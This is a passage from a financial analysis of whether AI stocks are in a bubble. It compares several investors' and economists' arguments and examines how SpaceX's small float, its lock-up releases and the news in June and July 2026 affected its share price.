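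Chanos also considers today's customers riskier than those of the 1990s. Companies like Coca-Cola and General Electric, which bought network equipment then, stayed profitable and simply ordered less. He says that unprofitable companies account for a larger share of spending now. This can be reconciled with Marex's table because the profitable cloud companies are building largely for customers that depend on investors' money. dshr quotes an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the roughly $2.1 trillion of signed contracts that Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon have yet to fulfil.

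A bust might also leave less behind than the last one did. The economist Paul Krugman pointed out in May that unused fibre stayed in the ground until people needed it, whereas AI chips go out of date quickly (Krugman 2026, in *Lunch Money with Paul Krugman and Heather Cox Richardson*). He also thought one to three AI developers might well end up as very profitable monopolies.

Chanos warned in June 2025 that customers could suddenly cut back (Fortune, 2025), but orders have so far continued, and Nvidia's sales have more than doubled since. This counts against his timing but doesn't refute his argument, because he expects suppliers' sales to look excellent until the cloud companies lose patience. The cloud companies' returns are therefore a better test of his argument than suppliers' sales.

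### Dean Baker: the economy cannot grow fast enough

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), places the bubble in share prices, as Schiff does, but he doubts that AI will change the economy as much as investors hope. In CEPR's *AI Bubble Monitor* (2026), a weekly tracker that began on 8 June, he argued that buyers of AI stocks were betting that productivity would soar, that AI companies would keep much of the gain as profit, and that American companies would not lose it to Chinese competitors.

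Baker spends the most time on the first bet. US productivity, the value of what people produce in an hour of work, has been growing by 1.5% to 2% a year. He calculates that it would have to grow by 4% to 5% a year for profits to justify current share prices. The most optimistic study he cites, by Antonin Bergeaud, estimates that AI would add 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, bringing it to 2.6% at best. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, expects AI to add only 0.07 points.

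Todd's findings give some reason to distrust such estimates, since AI models have repeatedly improved faster than experts expected. But Baker's case depends on AI's effect on the economy, and Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

Baker's comparison with the dot-com peak is less convincing. In mid-June he compared the main AI companies' average P/E ratio, which he put at 35.2, with a peak of 43.8 in 2000. The 43.8 is the economist Robert Shiller's figure for the whole stock market, which divides prices by average profits over the previous ten years. If Baker used a single year's profits for the AI companies, as he appears to have done, the two numbers measure different things. Marex's comparison uses the same measure for both periods and shows a much wider gap.

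Baker's argument is stronger when he compares the market with the economy. US shares are worth close to $80 trillion, more than two and a half times annual output, and profits are almost twice as large a share of the economy as in 2000. If the P/E ratio fell to its long-term average of just under 20, shareholders would lose about $40 trillion, or almost $300,000 per household. That would be far worse than the fall in SpaceX and would also hurt people who own no AI stocks.

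He tested SpaceX's price in a similar way. The company would need a profit of about $680 billion in 2036 for investors who bought at the first day's closing price to earn 20% a year. That is a sixth of the total after-tax profits that US companies are expected to make that year. Baker chose the 20% figure. A 10% return would require a profit of about $285 billion, which is still enormous for a company that makes a loss.

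### David Rosenthal: the bubble is in demand

David Rosenthal goes furthest, because he doubts the demand itself. In July he argued on his blog, dshr, that AI companies had used "massive subsidies" to inflate demand, selling their services for less than they cost to provide. Investors then treated this subsidized use as a guide to future sales. When the companies cut the subsidies, business customers began to reconsider, which Rosenthal took as one of many signs that the bubble was about to deflate.

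He had some evidence. Baker described companies that rewarded employees simply for using AI, known as "tokenmaxxing", and Amazon ranked its staff by how much they used it. Such use disappears when managers look at the bill. Microsoft had withdrawn most of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had halved its spending on AI, according to the investor Fred Hickey in Pod Street Week. Baker also reported that use of American models fell in the first week of July on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

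Anthropic's revenue kept growing as subsidies shrank, which suggests that subsidies hadn't created most of the demand. Its annual run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Todd put it at around $65 billion in September, so it grew by about $18 billion during the months when Baker and Rosenthal saw customers pulling back.

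Estimates of Anthropic's costs also weaken Rosenthal's argument. PitchBook (2026) put the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, at about 44% in the second quarter, so a dollar of sales cost about 56 cents to supply. The historian Heather Cox Richardson said in her May conversation with Krugman that the subsidy was $3 to $25 for every dollar of computing that people used. That cannot be true of Anthropic's customers on average if PitchBook is even roughly right. Anthropic also expected an operating profit of $559 million for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and SemiAnalysis estimated more than $1 billion for the next quarter.

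These figures date from before Anthropic had published audited accounts, and *How Anthropic makes money* named gross margin as the number Morningstar most wanted to see. Futurum Group warned that Anthropic's way of counting revenue makes it look larger than that of competitors with stricter methods. An average can also hide heavy users who pay less than they cost to serve. Anthropic is also only one company in the industry. OpenAI has signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, but its revenue was only about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to a report in The Information cited by Augment Pulse.

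Growth has slowed as well. Anthropic's run rate grew by roughly 39% a month between the end of 2025 and late May, then by about 10% a month until September. That is still fast, but paying for the data centres will take much more revenue. J.P. Morgan's analysts estimate that the industry must earn $650 billion a year to justify the $5 trillion they expect it to invest over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $100 billion in July was less than a sixth of that, although other companies sell AI too.

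Rosenthal is more persuasive about borrowing. He quotes a writer called Groundbreaker, who compares OpenAI with the American homebuyers of 2006. Many of them could keep up their payments only by refinancing, which required rising house prices. They began to default while prices were still rising, but more slowly. OpenAI pays for its computing partly with money from new investors, who have to accept a higher valuation each time. Its valuation rose 67% to 91% in each of four successive funding rounds, but the valuation it hoped for in its stock-market listing was only about 23% above that of the last round. OpenAI then postponed the listing.

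The evidence from late 2026 therefore contradicts the claim that subsidies created most of the demand for AI, at least in Anthropic's case. But it does not show that demand will grow fast enough to cover what AI companies have promised to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic owe the cloud companies about $1.05 trillion over several years, more than ten times their combined yearly sales at July's rate.

### Grantham, Dalio and Eisman

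Three other well-known investors are closer to Schiff. Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the fund manager GMO, agrees with him most. He thinks AI may be as important as the railways, and expects a bubble because "great technological innovations lead to great bubbles", as he wrote in *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026). He believes that US shares were already overpriced in 2021 and that the arrival of ChatGPT interrupted their fall. *Famed permabear warns SpaceX IPO could be laughed at in 50 years* (Altus, 2026) quotes him calling SpaceX's listing "the craziest IPO in the history of man".

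Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, said in an interview reported in August that Grantham was right. Like Schiff, he expects rising interest rates to help end the boom. The other cause he names is companies selling too many new shares. Lichtenberg counts SpaceX's listing and the planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. Dalio stressed that a bubble is a matter of degree, so his view is less absolute than Schiff's forecast that most AI stocks will go to zero.

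Steve Eisman, who became famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, would still own some AI stocks. He thinks SpaceX's price is ridiculous, but he did not advise anyone to bet against it, since ridiculous prices can last a long time. He expects companies that sell AI services to have little protection from competitors, because customers can easily switch from ChatGPT to Gemini or Claude. He prefers suppliers such as Nvidia and the network equipment makers Cisco and Arista (Tully, 2026, *Steve Eisman says everyone is buying the wrong AI stocks*).

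Investors who agree that there is a bubble can still disagree about which stocks are in it. Eisman's advice is almost the opposite of what Chanos's argument implies. If the cloud companies cut their orders, the suppliers' profits will fall first. Chanos considers Microsoft and Meta the best placed of the cloud companies because they can use AI on their own customers, while Eisman would avoid both.

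### Positions and points of dispute

| Who | Where the bubble is | View of AI itself | AI stocks they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff | Share prices, and to some extent spending | Real and useful | None; recommends gold |
| Marex | Mainly private companies | Already adding to large companies' profits | Gave no recommendation |
| Zlatev | No extreme bubble | Demand is real and growing | Considers Nvidia and memory-chip makers cheap |
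| Jonas | Not in SpaceX | One of SpaceX's strengths | SpaceX |
| Chanos | Spending, and the suppliers' profits | May be transformative | Rates Microsoft and Meta best among cloud companies |
| Baker | Share prices | Useful, but with modest effects so far | None |
| Rosenthal | Demand, and the borrowing based on it | Oversold with subsidies | None |
| Grantham | Share prices across the US market | Perhaps as important as railways | None named |
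| Dalio | Share prices, raised by borrowed money | Not his main concern | None named |
| Eisman | SpaceX; he also distrusts sellers of AI services | Possibly a great invention, but hard to profit from | Nvidia, Arista and Cisco |

| Question | Yes | No | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the chip suppliers' high profits last? | Zlatev, Eisman | Chanos, Hickey | Nvidia's sales after a large customer cuts its spending |
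| Will the cloud companies earn back what they spend? | Marex leans this way | Chanos | Their returns on new investment by mid-2027 |
| Would customers still want AI at its full cost? | Anthropic's estimated margins suggest so | Rosenthal | Audited margins at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Will AI raise productivity enough to justify share prices? | Buyers of the shares, by Baker's reckoning | Baker | US productivity growth of 4% or more for several years |
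| Was SpaceX worth more than its late-July price? | Jonas | Eisman, Grantham | SpaceX's profits over the next decade |

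## How much of the fall came from the supply of shares

If SpaceX's business barely changed between June and the end of July, as Jonas argued, something else must have moved the price, possibly the number of shares for sale. SpaceX may have reached $225 because investors were competing for less than 5% of the company, and then fallen because many more shares were coming onto the market. If so, the fall is weak evidence about AI stocks in general.

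### How a small float can raise a price

Investors rarely agree on what a company is worth. Those who think a share is underpriced can buy it, but those who think it is overpriced can only stay away or sell borrowed shares, as Chanos does. If this short selling is costly or impossible, the sceptics' opinions hardly affect the price. *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (2009) summarises the economist Edward Miller's 1977 argument that a share price reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority, as long as that minority can absorb all the shares on offer.

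In an invented example, eight investors, A to H, are each willing to hold up to ten shares of a company. A would pay up to $200 a share, B $180, C $160, and so on in steps of $20 down to H, who would pay $60. Their average valuation is $130. At first only 20 shares are on the market, and the founders hold the rest under a lock-up.

| What happens | Shares that need a buyer | Highest price at which they all sell |
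|---|---|---|
| Trading begins | 20 | $180 |
| The lock-up ends for 30 shares, and the founders sell 10 of them | 30 | $160 |
| The founders sell nothing, but G and H borrow 20 shares and sell them | 40 | $140 |
| The lock-up ends for 30 shares, and the founders sell them all | 50 | $120 |

The price falls by a third from the first row to the last, although nobody has changed their mind about the company. It starts far above the average valuation because only A and B need to be willing to pay it. Short selling lowers the price in the same way as releasing locked-up shares.

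But the example works only if A and B don't know that more shares are coming. If they do know, they should wait and pay $120. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the IPO, set out the release schedule on 3 June, nine days before trading began. If all buyers had taken the schedule into account, scarcity could not have lifted the share price to $225.

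*Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) explained why buyers might not wait. In its model, two groups of investors cannot sell short, and each puts too much trust in a different piece of news. Prices rise too high because the more optimistic group has more influence on them, as Miller argued, and because buyers pay more than they think a share is worth, expecting to resell it to someone even more enthusiastic. Each group assumes that the company's insiders share its opinion and will keep many of their shares. When the insiders sell more than expected, the price drops, even though everyone knew the date in advance.

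The float matters in this model because investors want a discount for taking on risk. Let D be the discount that one group would want for holding all the tradable shares by itself. D grows in proportion to the float. In the model's last round of trading, when nobody can resell any more, there are two possible outcomes:

- If the groups' valuations differ by more than D, the optimists hold everything, and the price is their valuation minus D.
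- If the valuations differ by less than D, both groups hold shares, and the price is the average valuation minus half of D.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the optimists value a share at $200, the sceptics value it at $100, and D is $20. The price is then $180. If the float grows fivefold, D rises to $100 and the price falls to $100.

Hong and colleagues then chose numbers to resemble the dot-com bubble, assuming that the bubble made up four fifths of the starting price, and calculated how far the price would fall as the float grew.

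| Float compared with the start | Fall if the bubble comes only from optimism | Fall if half of it comes from hopes of reselling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4% | 5% |
| 2 times | 7% | 15% |
| 2.5 times | 11% | 30% |
| 3 times | 15% | 51% |
| 4 times | 22% | 76% |

These figures depend on the assumption that there was a bubble, so they cannot show that SpaceX was in one. But the supply explanation doesn't justify the June price of $225. In this model, a small float makes a bubble larger, so anyone who attributes that price to SpaceX's small float is agreeing with Schiff that the shares were overpriced.

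The best evidence that float affects prices comes from China, where two of the same economists and a colleague studied several dozen companies with two classes of shares. The classes carried identical rights, but only Chinese investors could hold one and only foreigners could trade the other. Between 1994 and 2000 the domestic shares cost five times as much as the foreign shares on average. The gap was smaller at companies with more domestic shares on the market. Differences in the companies' prospects cannot explain the gap, because both classes had a claim on the same profits. But short selling was very difficult in China, and many of the investors were inexperienced, so the effect is probably smaller in the United States.

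Not every test supports Miller's argument, which implies that when investors disagree about a share, it is overpriced and should do badly later. In *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006) found the opposite when they measured disagreement by the spread of analysts' forecasts, after removing the part that reflected the analysts' own uncertainty.

### What happened when earlier lock-ups ended

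Share prices tend to dip slightly when a lock-up ends. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) examined 1,948 lock-ups, most of which lasted 180 days. Over the three days around the end of the lock-up, the shares returned 1.5% less than they normally would have. Trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher. The effect was much larger at companies with venture capital investors, who sold more aggressively than executives did.

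Even this small dip puzzled the researchers, because anyone can look up the date a lockup ends. Field said in CNNMoney's *Be wary of IPO lockup end* (2000) that "it shouldn't be there at all". The dip may persist because the trading costs of selling before the date and buying back afterwards would normally exceed the gain.

Internet companies' shares fell further. In *DotCom Mania* (2003), Ofek and Richardson studied 305 internet companies that went public between January 1998 and April 2000. They compared each company's shares with an index of internet stocks to separate the effect of the lock-up from sector-wide movements. The shares fell 5.3% behind the index in the days up to and including the end of the lock-up, and another 3.3% in the ten trading days after it.

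Ofek and Richardson's best-known figure is much higher, but it mostly measures lost outperformance rather than a fall in price. They report that before the crash of March 2000, internet shares fell by as much as 33% against the index over six months once their lock-ups ended. The shares had been beating the index by 0.23% a day before their lock-ups ended, and afterwards they roughly kept pace with it. The 8.6% around the end of the lock-up is a better guide to how far a price might drop.

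Ofek and Richardson also argued that the end of lock-ups helped burst the whole bubble. By the summer of 2000, almost $300 billion of internet shares had come out of lock-up. Insiders sold them over many months, and the sector ran out of optimists to buy them. The index fell from 1,030 to 430 in March and April 2000, while the supply of unlocked shares was growing quickly.

Schultz (2008) tested this explanation in *Downward‐Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares* and rejected it. Internet stocks lost 56% of their value in those two months and collapsed whether or not their lock-ups had ended. The number and value of the lock-ups that ended on a given day made almost no difference to the sector's return that day. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* also found little evidence that new supply caused the reversal. These findings make supply a poor explanation for a fall across a whole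 sector, though they are consistent with the dip that Ofek and Richardson measured at individual companies.

### SpaceX's release schedule

SpaceX's initial float was about 639 million shares, or 4.9% of the company. Hong and colleagues put the usual float for internet companies at about 20%.

The lock-up was also unusually complicated, with 15 release dates according to *Elon Musk can’t sell a single SpaceX share for a year* (Gerut, 2026). Avery Marquez of the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital told Gerut that the schedule was designed to stop billions of shares from reaching the market at once, which "could be catastrophic to the share price if everybody wanted to sell". The dates below count from the final prospectus of 11 June, and the numbers are the most that holders could sell.

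| Date (2026) | Shares released | Part of the whole company | Tradable shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June (listing) | 639 million | 4.9% | 0.64 billion |
| 6 August | 911.5 million | 6.9% | 1.55 billion |
| 20 August | 319 million | 2.4% | 1.87 billion |
| 9 and 10 September | 378 million | 2.9% | 2.25 billion |
| 24 September, 9 October and 24 October | 985 million | 7.5% | 3.23 billion |
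| Two trading days after the third-quarter results | About 1.3 billion | 9.9% | 4.53 billion |
| 8 December | 798 million | 6.1% | 5.33 billion |

News reports disagreed about the size of the August release. Axios put it at 12% of the total, while Miami Herald's *SpaceX stock erases all its gains and slides below IPO price* said that at least 20% of the shares would be released after the second-quarter results. The 911.5 million shares in the release were 7% of the whole company. They were 12% of the Class A shares, which trade on the exchange, but this leaves out 5.7 billion Class B shares, almost all of them Musk's. They were also about 20% of the shares under the 180-day lock-up, which is probably the source of the Miami Herald figure. The release's size relative to the float matters most for the share price. It could increase the float by 143%, a far larger percentage increase than from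 any later release in 2026.

The fall itself reduced the August supply of shares by a third. Another 456 million shares would have become available to sell if SpaceX had closed at $175.50 or more, 30% above its IPO price, on five of the ten trading days up to its first results. The price was far too low by then, so those shares stayed locked until December.

The lock-ups do not all end in December, as the Miami Herald reported. Some large investors agreed to a longer lock-up that releases about 1.8 billion shares in six stages during 2027. Musk cannot sell any of his roughly 6.4 billion shares until 12 June 2027. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida economist who studies IPOs, told Gerut he would not be surprised if Musk never sold any.

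### The price fell before the new shares arrived

No locked-up shares were released between 12 June and 5 August. SpaceX's shares fell from $225 to $108 while the float stayed the same, so locked-up shares cannot have pushed the price down directly. Supply could have affected the price only through short selling or because investors expected later releases.

Short sellers had few SpaceX shares to borrow. The lock-up agreement barred holders from lending their shares or hedging against a fall, so every borrowed share had to come from the float. At the internet companies Ofek and Richardson studied, short sellers had borrowed an average of 1.5% of all shares before the lock-up ended. The same proportion of SpaceX would have been about 197 million shares, or 31% of its float. Sceptics would therefore have found it harder to influence SpaceX's price than a typical internet company's.

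Options gave sceptics another way to bet against SpaceX. A put option gains value when a share falls, and buying one doesn't require borrowing shares. Battalio and Schultz, in *Options and the Bubble*, found that ordinary investors could use options to bet cheaply against internet stocks at the height of the dot-com bubble, and found no evidence that limits on short selling had affected prices. SpaceX's shares peaked on the day its options became available, which fits the idea that the price could stay so high only while sceptics were unable to bet against it. But one coincidence is weak evidence, especially as buyers also used the options to bet on a rise.

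Axios reported that by the end of July, short sellers were "piling in" ahead of the August release. Their sales may have deepened the last part of the fall, but it is hard to tell by how much because Axios did not say how many shares they had borrowed.

The remaining explanation is that investors expected more shares to reach the market, and Axios' *SpaceX jumps despite big stock unlock* (2026) reported that some analysts blamed the slide on this. But the schedule for releasing those shares was the same in July as in June, when investors were paying over $200 a share. The explanation works only if many buyers ignored the schedule at first, or if they came to believe that more insiders would sell. Both are plausible, and small investors, who bought heavily in June, may not have read the prospectus. Schiff did not warn about the lock-ups until 16 July, when the shares had already fallen more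 than 40% from their high.

SpaceX's share price fell after the company joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July, even though index funds had to buy the stock. Nasdaq had changed its rules to let companies join 15 days after an IPO, so the funds were buying while very few shares were available to trade. If the number of available shares were the main influence on the price, it should have risen. Traders may have bought earlier to sell to the funds, which would help explain both the recovery at the start of July and the fall that followed.

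### The release on 6 August

Ritter expected the August release to cause at most "a little bit of a further dip". He told Axios that lock-up releases push prices down, and that this one was unusually large compared with the float. But he said not all the shares would reach the market. Short sellers could also support the price, because they have to buy shares back eventually and might do so after the release.

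The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky was more worried. He told Axios that many holders needed to sell because they had pledged their stock to buy homes, "private islands, cars, whatever".

Ritter's caution was right, at least for the first day. The shares rose 6.1% that day, to about $115, and more than 255 million changed hands, roughly four times the average of the previous ten sessions. Even if newly released holders had sold all of those shares, that would have been only 28% of the shares they were free to sell.

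But a rise on one release date doesn't refute the supply explanation. Hong and colleagues cite research in which about 60% of newly listed companies did worse than expected on the day their lock-up ended, so roughly 40% did not. SpaceX also announced an AI chip factory in Texas on the day its shares rose, which investors seemed to like. Insiders at internet companies kept selling for at least six months after their lock-ups ended, so the first day is a poor measure of the total effect.

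The 6.1% rise recovered only a small part of the July loss, which makes it hard to argue that fear of this release caused most of the fall. If it had, investors must have overestimated how much the holders would sell, and the price should have recovered much of its loss once the holders sold less than expected.

### Whether SpaceX drew money out of other AI stocks

Kedrosky also thinks SpaceX's listing may have turned the market against AI stocks in general. Investors paid for SpaceX shares by selling other stocks, particularly those that had risen most during the year, such as chipmakers. Chip stocks fell sharply after the IPO, and Axios reported that these losses contributed to the near-collapse of the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Kedrosky expects the same to happen when Anthropic and OpenAI go public, if they also offer only a small part of their shares.

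The argument fits some of what happened in June. On 16 June SpaceX rose while chipmakers fell, as one would expect if investors were moving money from chipmakers to SpaceX. The Nasdaq also set its record at the beginning of June, just before the listing, when investors would have been raising cash.

But SpaceX raised only $85.7 billion, about a tenth of one percent of the nearly $80 trillion that all US shares are worth. Trading after the IPO takes no more money out of the market, because each buyer's payment goes to a seller who can spend it on other shares. SpaceX also planned to spend much of what it raised on data centres and chips, which would return some of the money to chipmakers as revenue. Selling concentrated in a few popular stocks could have lowered their prices for days or weeks, but it is unlikely to have caused a lasting fall.

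Kedrosky's account also explains July less well. If investors were selling chip stocks to buy SpaceX, SpaceX should have gone up, but it fell along with the chip stocks. By then investors must have been selling chip stocks for other reasons and putting the money elsewhere.

### Facebook in 2012

Facebook is the most encouraging precedent for SpaceX's shareholders. It went public at $38 in May 2012, and its shares fell as low as $19.69 that August. They passed $38 again in July 2013, more than 14 months after the listing.

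| | Facebook | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| IPO price | $38.00 | $135.00 |
| Low in the first months | $19.69 (August 2012) | $108.37 (31 July 2026) |
| Fall from the IPO price | 48% | 20% |

Facebook's IPO buyers had lost far more at this stage than SpaceX's had, and its shares later recovered, so a steep early fall does not prove that a company was overpriced in the long run. But people remember Facebook's example because of that recovery, and many companies that fell after their IPOs never recovered. From $108.37, SpaceX's shares would have to rise 25% for IPO buyers at $135 to break even, and 108% for those who bought at the June high of $225.

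### How much of the fall supply can explain

SpaceX fell by $93 between its highest close of $201.80 and its low on 31 July. The table gives a rough estimate of how much of that fall the supply of shares would explain if investors had marked them down in advance by as much as each earlier study found or calculated.

| Finding | Size of the effect | Fall from $201.80 | Part of the $93 |
|---|---|---|---|
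| Field and Hanka, three days around the end of a lock-up | 1.5% | $3 | 3% |
| Ofek and Richardson, about four weeks around it | 8.6% | $17 | 19% |
| Hong and colleagues, float grows 2.5 times, half the bubble from resale | 30% | $61 | 66% |
| Ofek and Richardson, six months, before the 2000 crash | 33% | $67 | 71% |

The second row is the most useful because it measures actual price falls at companies that, like SpaceX, were hyped and unprofitable. The third comes from a model that assumes a large bubble, and the fourth mostly counts lost outperformance. The effect of supply on SpaceX could be larger than in the second row, since its float was much smaller than usual and could grow more than eightfold by December. A reasonable guess is that supply explains about a fifth of the fall, perhaps a little more.

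The small float better explains the rise. SpaceX gained almost 50% in the few days between its IPO and its highest close, although little about its business had changed. With so few shares available, a small number of eager buyers could push the price up a long way. Losing those buyers can also make the price fall a long way. In the invented example, the price drops from $180 to $160 if investor A loses interest, even without any new shares. This helps explain why SpaceX fell so far and so fast, but not why buyers lost interest.

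A small float also can't explain why anyone valued SpaceX so highly, although it lets the most optimistic investors set the price. Econlib (2003) raised the same objection to the research on the dot-com bubble, arguing that a lock-up effect of a few percentage points could not explain how internet stocks came to be overvalued by 1,000%. Even SpaceX's IPO price, set before the shares began trading on the exchange, was more than double Morningstar's estimate.

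SpaceX's lock-ups explain even less about other AI stocks. Alphabet and Oracle fell too, and their shares have traded freely for decades.

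## What news moved SpaceX and other AI stocks in June and July

SpaceX shares fell $47 in three trading days, from their highest close of $201.80 on 16 June to $154.60 on 22 June. That was about half of the $93 they had lost by the end of July. They dropped 5% on 17 June and 3.6% on 18 June, according to Financial News' *SpaceX Plunges for Third Straight Day on Bond Issuance* (2026). Those two falls may have been mostly profit-taking, since the price had risen almost 50% in less than a week. The 16% drop on 22 June coincided with news, as did several later falls.

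| Date (2026) | News | SpaceX | Other AI stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | SpaceX announces its first bond sale | −16.4% | Nasdaq −1.3%, but Micron +6.8% |
| 23 June | SK Hynix plans to slow its AI memory business | Dips to about $147 | South Korea's main index has one of its worst days |
| 17 July | SpaceX had aborted a Starship launch the evening before | More than −5% | Chip stocks in the middle of a 17% fall |
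| 23 July | Alphabet and Tesla plan higher spending | About −4% during the week | Nasdaq −2.2%, Alphabet about −7% |
| 29 July | Meta's costs jump | −4.5% from 27 to 31 July | Meta about −7% in evening trading |

### The bond sale of 22 June

SpaceX planned to use the bond money to pay off a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term debt, according to its announcement, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026). Wealth Professional's *SpaceX loses nearly a quarter of its value in three trading days* reported that CNBC's sources expected the company to raise $20 billion. The next day, SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds.

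SpaceX (2026) agreed to pay interest rates ranging from 5.35% on bonds due in 2031 to 6.65% on bonds due in 2056, or about $1.46 billion a year in total. The fall in its shares cut SpaceX's market value by about $400 billion, 16 times the amount it borrowed. The cost of the debt can't explain a loss of that size, especially since some of the money only replaced an existing loan.

Investors may have worried more about how much cash SpaceX would need later. It had raised $85.7 billion from shareholders less than two weeks earlier and was already borrowing. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's had pointed to the company's "sustained negative free cash flow". Bloomberg Law reported that investors expected the bonds to be part of a "massive borrowing spree" for AI. But SpaceX had described its plans for data centres and AI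 chips before the listing, so people who paid $200 a share had little reason to be surprised that it needed more cash.

The bonds also did badly, losing about $305 million compared with US government bonds by Thursday evening, or 1.2% of what SpaceX had raised, according to Alliance News' *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (2026). This comparison removes the effect of general interest rates, so the loss means traders had become warier of SpaceX itself, though they were much less alarmed than shareholders.

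Commentators offered other reasons for the 22 June fall. Financial News mentioned a temporary outage at X. Randall (2026), in *SpaceX IPO rocket plunges $400B wiping $300B off Musk’s fortune*, blamed expectations of higher interest rates and a lower rating for SpaceX's environmental, social and governance standards. Interest rates are an unlikely cause. Property companies borrow heavily and usually suffer when rates rise, but they gained 1.38% that day, the most of any sector, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026).

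There is more support for worry about AI spending in general. Alphabet fell 6% during the day and was on course to lose more than $256 billion of market value, according to Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026). Alphabet's stake in SpaceX can't have contributed much to that loss. All its listed shares in other companies were worth $87.1 billion at the end of June, according to Alphabet (2026), so a 16% fall in all of them would have cost it about $14 billion.

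Chipmakers rose on the same day, with Micron gaining 6.8%, Intel more than 5% and AMD 2.65%. Investors were selling shares in companies that spend heavily on AI and buying shares in some of the companies that receive the money.

### Chip stocks in Seoul and New York

The selling reached chipmakers on 23 June. SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, had said it planned to slow its AI memory business. South Korea's Kospi index had its fifth-worst day, and by that Friday it was 10% below the previous week's record, according to *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (Ma, 2026).

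Holloway (2026), in *SpaceX Bond Issue Triggers Global Tech Sell-Off*, blamed SpaceX's bonds for falls in tech stocks from Seoul to London. The timing is consistent with this, because Seoul's Tuesday session began after SpaceX fell on Monday. But shares in Micron, a competitor of SK Hynix, rose sharply on the day SpaceX announced the bonds. SK Hynix's own plans better explain why memory-chip stocks fell.

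Strong results from Micron briefly calmed investors on Wednesday. Apple then raised prices because of chip shortages, and a report that OpenAI might postpone its listing to 2027 sent shares down again. Analysts at the research firm Capital Economics considered the swings a sign of excess, since similar sell-offs had previously happened only in bear markets, such as the dot-com crash. They still expected US shares to rise until the end of 2026 before falling 21% in 2027.

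US chip stocks had their worst weeks in July. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which follows 30 chipmakers, doubled in the first half of 2026 and then lost 17% by 24 July (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*). It was still about 67% higher than in January. The index had moved by 5% or more on 17 days that year, so a single bad day is weak evidence that a bubble has burst.

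### The slow fall of early July and the postponed Starship flight

SpaceX fell about 16%, from $162 on 2 July to $135.27 on 15 July. The drop was as large as the one on 22 June but took two weeks.

Reuters collected several explanations for the fall. Justus Parmar, whose firm Fortuna Investments owns SpaceX shares, thought many holders wanted to cash in some of their shares. Most early holders couldn't sell yet because of the lock-ups, so this could apply only to people who owned shares in the float. Daniela Hathorn of the broker Capital.com mentioned profit-taking and investors' second thoughts about SpaceX's value, which describes the fall more than it explains it. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers thought SpaceX had produced no recent news to remind people why they had bought the shares, which would mean the June price depended on continued excitement.

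SpaceX planned to launch its Starship rocket on Thursday 16 July, the rocket's first flight since the company's listing, but some engines did not start and the computer aborted the launch. SpaceX decided to replace two engines and try again early the next week. Redmond reported that the shares fell 3% on Thursday and more than 5% on Friday.

The abort cannot have caused Thursday's fall, because the launch window opened at 6:45 p.m. in New York, after the stock market had closed with SpaceX's shares below their IPO price. It could have contributed to Friday's fall, but that was the fifth in a row and took more than $85 billion off the company's market value. A delay of a few days can't account for a loss that large by itself. Investors may have taken the engine trouble as a sign of longer delays, which would matter because SpaceX's plans for orbital data centres depend on launching Starship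 thousands of times a year.

### Alphabet, Meta and the other big spenders

Alphabet reported mostly strong second-quarter results on the evening of Wednesday 22 July. Revenue grew 24%, cloud revenue 82% and operating profit 30%. Alphabet also had $514 billion in signed cloud contracts still to fulfil. Its shares fell about 7% the next day.

Investors disliked Alphabet's spending plans. The company now expected capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, above the $187.8 billion analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). It also said spending would rise significantly in 2027. Alphabet had spent slightly less in the second quarter than analysts forecast, so the surprise was in its plans for later spending.

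Tesla fell 14.5% the same day after it reported weak profits and Musk warned of a year of massive capital spending. Amazon lost 4.6% and Meta 3.4%, although neither had reported earnings yet, according to *US stocks plunge as Alphabet, Tesla shares tumble, oil prices rise* (闫 [Yan], 2026). Worry about new Chinese open-weight models added to the selling that week.

Meta reported on 29 July that its costs had grown 55% and its operating profit had fallen 8%, and its shares dropped as much as 10% in evening trading before recovering to a loss of 7%, according to Roytburg (2026). Microsoft's shares had already fallen 21% for the year before its July results, because investors feared that the company was falling behind despite spending more than $190 billion.

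Schiff announced on an episode of The Peter Schiff Show that the AI trade had "cracked". The episode notes give several figures for that week, and most of them are accurate.

| | Schiff's show notes | Wire reports |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Fell 10% | Fell about 7% on 23 July |
| Tesla | Fell 18% | Fell 14.5% on 23 July |
| Amazon and Meta | Fell | Fell 4.6% and 3.4% on 23 July |
| Microsoft | "Nearly in a bear market" | Down 21% since January |
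| Oracle | Down 41% since January | No figure from Xinhua or Bloomberg |
| Yearly AI capital spending | About $750 billion | $724 billion of total capital spending at four companies |

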